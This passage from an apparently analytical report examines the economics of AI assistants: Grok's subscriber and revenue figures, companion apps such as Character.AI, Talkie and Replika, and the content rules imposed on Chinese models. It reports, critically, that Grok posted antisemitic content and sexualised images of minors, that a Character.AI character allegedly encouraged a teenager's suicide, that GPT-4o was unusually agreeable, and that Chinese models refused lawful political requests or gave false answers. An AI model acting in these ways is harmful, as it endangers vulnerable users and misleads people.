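SuperGrok subscribers are 1.6% of the people who use Grok's features. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, compares this with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025 and quotes several analysts who doubt that Grok's users are attached enough to it to pay. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Grok in two ways.

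First, some people subscribe to X Premium partly for Grok. If every subscriber did, and all of them used it, the conversion rate would be 5.4%, slightly better than ChatGPT's. The true rate is between the lower estimate and 5.4%, and probably nearer the lower estimate, since X sold Premium subscriptions before Grok existed.

The other problem is that the 117 million users include anyone who once asked Grok to explain a post on X, while most people who use ChatGPT have deliberately opened it. If only 40 million of them had gone to Grok's own app or website, the 1.9 million subscribers would be 4.8% of that group, and Grok would look quite normal. The 1.6% alone therefore can't show that Grok's values repel paying customers or fail to attract them.

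Grok's revenue is harder to trace because SpaceX reports Grok and X together in one AI segment. In 2025 the segment took in $3,201 million, of which $1,844 million came from advertising, essentially all of it on X. The remaining $1,357 million is listed under "AI Solutions & Infrastructure", which includes X and Grok subscriptions, data licensing and other sales. The Innovation Attorney points out that the prospectus gives no separate figure for Grok subscriptions or for xAI's sales to software developers.

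Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX* reports that Grok and X subscriptions brought in about $365 million in 2025, but the figure in the filing is the increase in subscription revenue. The accounts show that revenue from AI Solutions & Infrastructure rose by $465 million, from $892 million in 2024 to $1,357 million in 2025. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) divides that increase into $365 million from subscriptions, $88 million from data licensing, and a small remainder. Advertising revenue rose by $116 million, which also matches the accounts exactly.

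Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, labels the $365 million correctly but makes the same mistake with advertising, giving the $116 million increase as the year's total.

Total subscription revenue in 2025 was therefore between $365 million and about $1.27 billion. The lower figure assumes there was no subscription revenue the year before, and the upper figure is the $1,357 million minus $88 million, the least that could have come from data licensing. Digital Applied cites an estimate by The Information that X and Grok subscriptions combined were bringing in money at an annual rate of about $1 billion by February 2026, which is within that range.

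The segment had an operating loss of $6.355 billion in 2025, four times the loss of the year before, while revenue grew by 22%. Most of the increase in the loss came from research and development spending, which rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion. The segment also spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings.

The break-even calculation from the theory section can now use real costs. If SuperGrok subscribers paid an illustrative average of $20 a month, 1.9 million subscribers would bring in $456 million a year. Covering $5.1 billion of research and development at that price would take about 21 million subscribers, eleven times as many, before counting the cost of answering their questions. Some of that research was for X, but covering even half of it would take more than 10 million subscribers.

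Grok has survived because others cover its losses. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI segment lost. Joining SpaceX also lowered the interest rate on xAI's debts. In June 2025, xAI had borrowed $3 billion at 12.5% interest. In March 2026, a month after the takeover, SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan and used part of it to repay that debt and others. The new loan's effective rate was 4.58% at the end of the month. Lenders charged less because they were lending to a company with rockets and satellites, not because of Grok's appeal to users.

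### Revenue from renting computers to rivals

SpaceX's AI business looked much healthier a few months later. Its AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.6 billion, more than nine times the figure a year earlier, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). The segment made an operating profit of $431 million after a loss of $1.3 billion the quarter before, according to *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (onvista, 2026). Onvista describes it as the segment around the chatbot Grok, so a reader could easily conclude that Grok had become a commercial success.

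Most of the money came from renting out computers. SpaceX built large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run Grok, and now rents part of them to other AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or about half of the segment's revenue. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

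| Period | AI segment revenue | Where it came from | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.62 billion | Advertising $1.73 billion, everything else $0.89 billion | Loss of $1.56 billion |
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | Advertising $1.84 billion, everything else $1.36 billion | Loss of $6.36 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $0.82 billion | X and Grok, before the Anthropic contract | Loss of $2.47 billion |
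| Second quarter 2026 | $2.56 billion | New computing contracts $1.6 billion, everything else about $0.96 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $7.56 billion | Mostly computing contracts | Profit of $0.43 billion |

The first-quarter revenue is from Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are from SiliconANGLE (2026).

The closest estimate of Grok's own income comes from the second quarter. Without the $1.6 billion from computing contracts, the segment's revenue was about $960 million. If advertising stayed at its 2025 average of about $460 million a quarter, roughly $500 million came from subscriptions to X and Grok, data licensing, sales to developers and other sources. Grok's own income must have been less than that. By comparison, the segment spent an average of nearly $1.3 billion a quarter on research and development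 in 2025.

One customer, listed in SpaceX's accounts only as "Customer B", provided 19.5% of the company's revenue that quarter. Total revenue was $7.81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), so this customer paid about $1.5 billion, over 50% more than Grok's subscribers and X's users and advertisers combined. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes this customer to be Anthropic, whose assistant is mainstream.

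The third-quarter results also include Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion. Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026) credits the growth to computing contracts, Cursor, rising use of Grok's models and a new personal agent called Grok Bot, but doesn't break down the revenue by source. Cursor's customers pay for help writing software, so their spending doesn't measure demand for Grok's opinions.

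Musk called Grok Bot the fastest-growing product he had ever seen, according to Ekonomist's *SpaceX 2026’nın 3. çeyreğinde rekor kırdı* (2026). Almost any product grows fast in its first weeks, and the claim is hard to assess without user numbers.

The segment's profit also leaves out most of what SpaceX is still investing in AI, because accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years. AI took $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. The data centres may turn out to be a very good business, but they would earn the same rent if Grok had ChatGPT's values, and perhaps more if SpaceX closed Grok and rented out the computers Grok uses.

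### Business and government customers

Grok has made less headway with businesses than with the public. In data from Ramp, which tracks companies' use of AI, xAI had 3% business adoption, compared with 40% each for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's lead of about 13 to 1 over xAI was more than twice ChatGPT's lead over Grok among American adults in the Pew survey.

Bundling could explain some of this, since individual users come across Grok while scrolling through X and companies don't. Quality may also play a part. Keith Snyder, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, thinks xAI's models are less sophisticated than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves businesses with little reason to choose Grok on its own. Evan Bailyn, whose firm studies how companies win paying customers, describes Grok as a "nice to have" addition to X.

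Neither mentions politics or scandals, though both could matter to an employer. A manager who gives staff an assistant is partly responsible for what it produces, and Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images of minors would be hard to defend. A survey of companies that considered Grok and rejected it could show how often such output was the reason.

The weakness matters because SpaceX's plans depend on business customers. It told investors that the AI market could be worth $26.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for business software and only $760 billion for consumer subscriptions. Its purchase of Cursor also fits this strategy. According to the theory section, a company training its own frontier model would have to seek ordinary customers or rely on outside money, and SpaceX is doing both.

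Governments are unusual customers because they can openly favour an assistant's politics. Under the Trump administration's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", federal agencies may buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings notes that the order's definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. SpaceX's prospectus also describes Grok as "truth-seeking".

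Early contracts show little sign that this gave Grok an advantage. In July 2025, less than a week after the antisemitic posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got contracts with the same limit, so the award suggests that officials wanted several suppliers and that the scandal had not disqualified xAI. Two months later, xAI agreed to provide Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency, after OpenAI and Anthropic had offered theirs for a dollar. At those prices, an agency's decision to adopt an assistant shows almost nothing about how much it values the product.

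### Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search

The two smaller conservative assistants are closer to a test of politics alone, because neither has Grok's image tools, companions or huge data centres. Arya, the more distinctive of the two, was the most conservative of the seven assistants Brookings tested, on both the social and economic scales of the Political Compass. On Pew's quiz, it fell into the group furthest to the right, "faith and flag conservatives". With Arya, Gab showed that a small company can make a model conservative on most subjects.

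Truth Search's answers to Pew's quiz placed it in the "outsider left," and the conservative sources it cited often had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for broadcasters, for example, it cited articles about Trump at the United Nations and about the Chinese Communist Party.

The large surveys and trackers don't list Truth Search or Arya, though the 2% for "other" services in the Ipsos survey puts a rough ceiling on their combined use. If reliable figures existed, high use of Truth Search would suggest that a conservative brand is enough to attract users, while high use of Arya would suggest that people want conservative answers badly enough to put up with garbled ones.

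The apparent obscurity of Gab's and Truth Social's assistants is weak evidence that few people want a conservative assistant. Both networks have fewer users than X to show an assistant to, and Arya's poor quality also holds it back. Settling the question would take an assistant with Arya's opinions and ChatGPT's quality, which no company has yet offered.

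## Companion and roleplay apps

Companion apps differ from mainstream assistants in how they treat the user rather than in their politics. They present themselves as a character, such as a girlfriend, a vampire or a strict teacher, instead of a tool, and most also drop the emotional distance that OpenAI wants its assistant to keep. OpenAI's rules would hardly let ChatGPT promise to be "always on your side", as Luka's Replika does, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*.

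Of the usual defaults, companion apps differ most on the limit on sexual content. Character.AI, one of the largest, restricts adult conversations. Sacra's *Character.AI*, a profile by a private-company research firm, describes smaller rivals, such as JanitorAI and DreamGF, that compete with it by allowing such conversations. Talkie, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, has a Chinese version called Xingye, which must comply with China's ban on pornography.

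On Character.AI, users create characters by writing a description, some personality traits and sample dialogue. The company decides only what the characters are allowed to do, so its values show in those limits.

The apps also earn money in different ways. Character.AI is free to use, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for faster replies and extras such as voice calls, and it has begun to sell advertising. Talkie relies mostly on advertising. Chai, a smaller app, sells tokens that users spend as they chat. Replika depends on subscriptions, and in early 2023 charged $69.99 a year for a plan that let users make the character a romantic partner.

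### Character.AI's users and income

Character.AI had 20 million monthly active users in August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*. Sacra gives the same number for early 2024, so the audience seems to have stopped growing well before the company restricted teenagers. Sacra estimates that Character.AI reached a run rate of $30 million in July 2025 and reports that the company expected $50 million by the end of the year.

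A $30 million run rate is $1.50 a year for each monthly user. Roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, and at $20 a month they would have brought in about $12 a year for every user, paying or not. That is eight times as much, without counting sales to businesses and developers. (OpenAI usually counts users by the week, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower.)

If all of Character.AI's income had come from subscriptions at full price, it would have had about 250,000 subscribers, or 1.25% of its monthly users. Advertising income would lower that estimate, and discounts would raise it.

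The low income is surprising because people spend so long in the app. Character.ai's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, puts the average at 80 minutes a day, close to YouTube's 84 and above Instagram's 70, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That average can only describe people who open the app on a given day, who made up a little over 6 million of the 20 million users.

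Six million people at 80 minutes a day each comes to 8 million hours a day. Over a year at that rate, $30 million is about one cent an hour.

Long conversations are also expensive to provide. Sacra says running the models costs Character.AI millions of dollars a month, and even $2 million a month would use up $24 million of its $30 million. A subscriber who chats for three hours a day pays the same $9.99 as one who chats for ten minutes. Time spent is therefore partly a measure of the app's costs, though it looks like the app's most impressive number.

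The price of Google's deal with Character.AI can be a misleading guide to the app's value. In August 2024, Google hired the company's founders and licensed its technology in a deal the Financial Times valued at $2.7 billion, 90 times the app's run rate a year later. Google did not take over the app, so it was presumably paying for researchers and technology and had little interest in the audience.

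After the founders left, Character.AI stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others. This is the cheaper of the two options in the earlier break-even example, but it also lets any competitor download much the same technology. Character.AI's remaining advantages are its library of millions of characters and its users' habits.

### Talkie's accounts

Talkie's finances are much better documented, because MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish financial statements. MiniMax's draft prospectus gives revenue, users and paying users for each of its consumer apps, combining Talkie and Xingye as one product. The revenue figures come from the financial statements, while the user numbers are the company's own count of devices and user accounts.

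The table compares Talkie with Hailuo AI, MiniMax's video generator, and with the estimates for Character.AI and Replika. The last column scales nine-month figures up to a year.

| Product and period | Monthly active users | Revenue | Revenue per monthly user, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye, 2024 | 14.7 million | $19.5 million | $1.32 |
| Talkie and Xingye, January to September 2025 | 20.1 million | $18.8 million | $1.25 |
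| Character.AI, July 2025 (estimate) | 20 million | $30 million run rate | $1.50 |
| Replika (estimate) | about 2 million | $24 million to $30 million a year | $12 to $15 |
| Hailuo AI, January to September 2025 | 5.6 million | $17.5 million | $4.12 |

Talkie and Character.AI had almost the same number of users in 2025 and earned almost the same amount per user. One app's figures come from company accounts and the other's from an outside estimate, so their similarity makes the estimate more credible.

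Advertising provided 75% of Talkie's revenue in 2024 and 60% in the first nine months of 2025. Advertisers pay when users see or click on ads, so this income is evidence that people spent time in the app, but not that they would have paid for a companion.

More Talkie users are paying, but each spends little. The number who bought something rose from 489,000 in the first nine months of 2024 to 1.39 million in the same months of 2025. Their average spending over the nine months fell from about $7.40 to $5.40, less than the price of one month of Character.AI's subscription. At least 51 million devices used Talkie in the 2025 period, counting only new ones, so at most 2.7% of them can have produced a payment.

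MiniMax also makes the video generator Hailuo AI, whose paying users spent $56 each in those nine months, about ten times as much as Talkie's. Hailuo earned more than three times as much per monthly user. Customers can sell its videos or use them at work. The videos are expensive to produce, so Hailuo's higher prices don't prove higher profits. But they suggest that Talkie's low income has more to do with what it sells than with MiniMax's ability to charge customers.

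MiniMax's totals show little sign that emotional attachment keeps people using a companion app for longer. By September 2025, 147 million devices had used Talkie or Xingye at some point, and about one in seven of them was active in an average month that year. The proportion was about the same for Hailuo AI, although Hailuo was newer and had less time to lose users. A small, devoted group could easily go unnoticed in totals this large.

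MiniMax spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, over four times Talkie's revenue, and Talkie accounted for 82% of the new users MiniMax's consumer apps gained that year. MiniMax then cut promotion spending by 31% in the first nine months of 2025, but Talkie's new users fell by only 7% and its monthly users rose by 62%. MiniMax doesn't say how much of the cut fell on Talkie, but this is fairly good evidence that people didn't need much persuading to use the app.

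Users also came when the technology was poor. KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier, but risks loom* reports that MiniMax rushed Talkie to a global release in June 2023, after a trial run in China, knowing that it had faults. A former engineer recalled that the model in development in late 2022 misread ellipses, and that the team worked around the problem because the model "wasn't that smart yet". Talkie gained millions of users in 2023 although ChatGPT had a far better model, which suggests that these users did not see ChatGPT as a substitute.

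Talkie did not earn enough to fund MiniMax's research. According to MiniMax's *Financial Information*, the company's consumer apps together cost more to provide than they brought in during 2024, even before research and marketing, and kept less than 5% of their revenue as gross profit in the first nine months of 2025. Research and development cost $180 million in those nine months, nearly ten times what Talkie earned.

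MiniMax has since built a model called M2-her specifically for Talkie and Xingye. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the model is designed for more natural and personal conversation. But the company's growth has come from other products. Talkie brought in 64% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024. According to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), all its consumer apps together brought in 37% in the first half of 2026, and services for developers and businesses had grown eightfold in a year. The announcement credits Hailuo AI by name for the growth in consumer revenue and gives no separate figure for Talkie.

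Unlike other companion apps, Replika earns about as much per monthly user as ChatGPT, $12 to $15 a year, if Sacra's estimates are right. Luka said in early 2023 that 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users subscribed, or 12.5%. This is partly because an app built around subscriptions attracts fewer people who are only curious. Romance may be another reason, since users had to subscribe to make their Replika a partner rather than a friend. Replika is therefore the best place to look for evidence that users will pay for a particular permission. Luka withdrew one in February 2023, when it removed erotic roleplay.

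### Replika's ban on erotic roleplay

Paying users could once have sexual conversations with their Replikas. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth, whose companion, Lily Rose, had been a friend, then a lover and then, by a setting in the app, his wife. After three years, the chatbot began rejecting his advances. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, confirmed that the app no longer allowed adult content.

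A change like this is better evidence of whether values attract customers than any comparison between products, because the name, the avatar and the user's shared history with the character all stayed the same. The evidence is still imperfect, because Luka also changed the underlying model from time to time, and some users may have been reacting to a new model as well as to a new rule.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied users' reactions to the update. Many users felt as though someone else had taken their companion's place. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments. They also found that users of companion apps felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and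 expected to mourn its loss more than that of various other products.

These results support two readings. One is that the permission itself mattered, since changing it alone made the product worth much less to existing users. The other is that users were attached to a particular companion and grieved for it. Someone who only wanted explicit text could have switched apps and lost little, but Butterworth could not get Lily Rose anywhere else.

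Users' grief over losing a permission is also a poor measure of how many customers it attracts. People tend to value what they have lost above what they never had, and those who complained the loudest were probably among the most attached. Someone who had never used the old Replika might not have missed anything.

Luka's response fits this distinction. In late March 2023, it let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, while newer customers stayed under the new rules. If erotic roleplay had been essential for winning new customers, Luka would have had a strong reason to restore it for everyone. Luka apparently thought that it could attract new customers without the feature, or that the legal risk outweighed the sales, but that it had to keep existing users happy.

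Luka has not published revenue from before and after the ban, so how much the ban cost the company is unknown. Luka had 2 million users in 2023, and Sacra later estimated about 2 million monthly users. These figures don't suggest a collapse, though they may not measure the same thing.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

ChatGPT users reacted similarly when they lost a model that OpenAI had never sold as a companion. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some described losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

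Here too the brand and the app stayed the same. The rules on politics and sex had not changed much either, so the most likely cause of the protest was the change in the model's manner. GPT-4o had been warmer and more inclined to agree with people. Like the experiments on agreeable chatbots, the episode suggests that some people will defend an assistant that makes them feel understood, even if it was built as a tool.

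OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and this time it went ahead despite new protests. The company said that just 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but only subscribers could choose it. If about 5% of users pay, 0.1% of all users is about 2% of subscribers.

The GPT-4o users would number about 245,000, based on Similarweb's estimate of 245 million daily users of ChatGPT's app in April 2026. That is roughly how many subscribers Character.AI could have had if each paid full price. Some of the GPT-4o users surely preferred the model for writing or out of habit. A group that size could sustain a companion app, but it was too small to change a mainstream company's plans.

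### Character.AI after its ban on under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports. Until then, it limited them to two hours of these conversations a day and planned to lower the limit gradually.

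This change removed customers, whereas Replika's removed a behaviour. Adults kept the same characters and limits on sex, so the ban gives no evidence of whether they valued what the characters were allowed to do. It does give some evidence of why teenagers came. According to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, they could still visit the site to read old chats, create characters and make videos and stories. If they had come mainly for the brand or the community, many should have stayed. Anand conceded that users spent a much smaller share of their time on those features than on chatting.

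It is hard to say how many customers the company lost. Before the ban, it said that under a tenth of its users had said they were under 18. The true share was probably higher, since teenagers have reasons to claim to be older, and The Decoder reports that most users belonged to Generation Z or were younger. Teenagers are less likely than adults to have a credit card, so the ban may have reduced subscriptions less than it reduced user numbers and advertising revenue.

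Character.AI is a private company and doesn't publish its accounts. Clank's *Character.AI Review 2026* (2026), a blog post that relies heavily on user ratings, is one of the few descriptions of the app after the ban. It still gives the number of monthly users as 20 million, which may be the old figure repeated. It also reports that the app's rating in Google's store had fallen to 1.5 out of 5 by mid-May 2026, and attributes the fall to age checks by face scan, advertisements in the middle of conversations, and the replacement of older models.

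The company made all three of those changes to satisfy regulators, earn more or spend less, and none of them concerns what characters may say about sex or politics. Replacing the models may have made familiar characters suddenly behave differently, as happened at Replika. But angry users are more likely than contented ones to rate an app, and a low rating doesn't mean that people have stopped using it. In Pew's survey, three months after the ban, 3% of American adults said they used Character.AI. Without an earlier figure from the same survey, we can't tell whether that was a rise or a fall.

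### Lawsuits, age checks and new laws

The ban was a response to legal pressure. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become obsessed with one of its characters, killed himself. She alleged that the character had encouraged him. Other families also sued, and the attorney general of Texas began investigating whether the company marketed itself deceptively to children. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others without disclosing the terms.

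For a company with a $30 million run rate, such costs can be decisive. A hypothetical $10 million settlement would equal four months of revenue. OpenAI has faced similar lawsuits over ChatGPT, but it can spread the cost over a far larger business.

Age checks are an ongoing expense. Character.AI runs every user through a model that estimates age from behaviour on the site and outside data. Adults it mistakes for children have to prove their age to another company, Persona, for example with an official document. People who use an app for private or embarrassing conversations may be especially unwilling to identify themselves, so the checks could drive away adults the law was not intended to exclude.

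Critics think the age limit doesn't address the main problem. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents families suing the company, says the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives" to design such products differently, and that some adults are vulnerable too. The companies would answer that most adults use the apps harmlessly. But an app that depends on advertising does have the incentive Jain describes, because it earns more when people stay longer.

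Several governments have turned these concerns into law. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. Since January 2026, California has also required protections for minors, including measures against sexually explicit material, and has let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Reminders cost little to add, but the right to sue is more serious for a company that earns $1.50 a year from each user. A single successful claim would cost it a year's revenue from more than 600 users.

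Italy acted earlier than either state. Its data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, in the same weeks that Replika lost its erotic roleplay. The authority fined the company €5 million in 2025, which is at least two months of Replika's revenue based on Sacra's estimate.

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 would have required providers to watch for emotional dependence, interrupt users after two hours of continuous conversation and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable the custom human-like agents in their assistants, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). MiniMax's latest results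 end on 30 June, so they don't cover Xingye's performance under the rules.

The large companies' retreat might help specialised apps such as Xingye by reducing competition, but only if those apps can afford to comply with the same rules.

### What larger companies copied

Mainstream companies have copied companion apps' characters much more readily than their sexual content. Meta has put AI characters into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and OpenAI lets users build custom chatbots with their own personalities. xAI went further with its flirtatious animated companions. The Decoder links Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's focus on personalised chatbots to the long hours people spend on Character.AI. Sacra points out that mainstream companies can offer characters at a loss to keep people on their other services, while Character.AI has to cover its costs from characters alone.

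These copies do not seem to have taken most of the specialised apps' users. Character.AI's audience was flat between early 2024 and August 2025, which could reflect competition, but Talkie's grew quickly over much of the same period. As the surveys showed, some people also look for company in a general assistant with no special character.

OpenAI came closest to copying the apps that allow sexual content. After critics objected to Sam Altman's promise of erotica for verified adults, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI shelved the plan five months later.

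Accounts differ on why OpenAI retreated from its NSFW chatbot plans. The Next Web describes objections from staff, advisers and investors. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* says that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products, the same explanation it had given for closing its video app, Sora, earlier that week. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

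All of these explanations may be true, but they imply different things about the market. If OpenAI was simply cutting side projects, it must have expected erotica to earn less than other uses of the same staff and computers. If investors and advisers stopped it, demand may have been large but outweighed by the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI has never released the feature, so nobody knows how many users of companion apps would have moved to ChatGPT. A release would have been an unusually good test of whether Replika's subscribers were paying for permission to have erotic chats or for the companion they already knew, since in the first case many would have left for ChatGPT.

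### Different values or a different kind of product

Much of the evidence suggests that people see companion apps as entertainment and don't compare them with general assistants. MiniMax calls Talkie an entertainment platform and, like the makers of many free games, earns money from it mainly through advertising. Character.AI's users spend 80 minutes a day on it, similar to YouTube and TikTok. People accepted Talkie even when its model was weak. Someone who uses a companion app probably hasn't rejected ChatGPT's values, and may well use ChatGPT for other things, such as homework.

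On this view, a companion app is a little like a novel, while ChatGPT is more like an encyclopedia. Readers can buy a novel that contains a murderer's opinions without wanting a publisher that approves of murder, and users can likewise enjoy a character with objectionable opinions without wanting a company that shares them.

Companion apps allow things that mainstream assistants don't, and they would have little to offer with mainstream defaults. Their values must therefore have a large effect on how much people use them. Replika's users, for example, valued the product less after it stopped allowing one of these things.

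Only some values matter here, mostly because the product can't be made without them. Characters who stay in role and show affection seem to be essential, since every successful app has them. Explicit sex is not essential, since Character.AI restricted it and still reached about 20 million monthly users, roughly the same number as Talkie. Replika, which built its subscription around romance, had about a tenth as many. Intimacy may raise the amount each user pays. Replika earned eight to ten times as much per user as Character.AI, although its subscription model could account for much of that gap.

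A company that makes a general assistant could attract some companion-app users by adding a character mode or keeping an older, warmer model available, without changing how the assistant handles politics or ordinary work. But if each user brought in only $1.25 to $1.50 a year, the company would have little financial reason to take on the lawsuits and age checks that come with serving them, unless it thought it could charge as Replika does.

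## Chinese models built under state content rules

A company that offers an assistant to the public in China has less freedom to decide what it may say than the makers of companion apps have with their characters, because the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* restrict the assistant's answers. The Measures forbid content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

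*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how the state enforces its content rules. Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a report from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. The regulator also checks services after release. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

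### How a company shows that it complies

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a standard from the national cybersecurity technical committee TC260, details the content rules. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest include copyright, privacy and unreliable answers. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing developer Zhipu helped draft it.

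Companies must first clean their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", nor any information that China blocks. They then test the finished model in two ways:

- **Answers.** The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tries at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** From a second bank, it picks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. From a third, it picks 300 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse at most 5%.

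The third bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China, which gives it a reason to train the model to give approved answers. However, companies can write their own questions and run their own assessments. CEIAS points out that a model could pass while still refusing many harmless questions close to a forbidden subject.

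A company must also check what users type, using a classifier and a list of forbidden keywords, which should have at least 10,000 entries. If a user enters forbidden content three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company must take measures such as suspending the service. A successor standard, in force since November 2025, still lists violations of core socialist values as a main category of risk.

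### Filters and trained weights

A company can restrict an assistant by filtering out certain requests or answers on its servers, or by training the model to avoid them. TC260 requires both. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that the difference matters abroad because a filter affects only the company's own service, while a trained restriction stays in the model when others run its weights.

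DeepSeek appears to censor its models through both a server filter and training. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model with Mandarin prompts on 646 sensitive topics, sent through the company's programming interface. Some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". People who run the downloaded weights would not see this message, because the filter stays on DeepSeek's servers. But R1dacted, a study summarised by CEIAS, found that R1 was also censored when run locally. *DeepSeek for healthcare* attributes the censorship in local copies to post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's answers after it has learned from a large body of text.

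What a foreign user encounters therefore depends on how they reach the model.

| Route | Company's filter | Restrictions in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or programming interface | Yes | Yes |
| Original weights on the user's computer or another company's servers | No, though the host may add its own | Yes |
| Weights retrained to remove the restrictions | No | Reduced, if the retraining worked |
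| A new model trained on the original's answers | No | Possibly some |

The last route, distillation, uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the distilled model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT has some interest in showing that distillation is safe because it sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models. The result also doesn't mean that distillation always removes the restrictions.

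### What audits have found

In their peer-reviewed study, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions on Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Most of the Chinese models dated from 2023, so DeepSeek's figure is the most relevant to recent products.

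Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu also checked whether the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious overall. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably, so general caution can't explain all of the gap on sensitive ones. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one of them released before the Measures took effect. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM came out of academic research, which might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation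 was the cause.

Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the location, setting each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. When asked in English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in foreign democracies and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do the same for Chinese cities.

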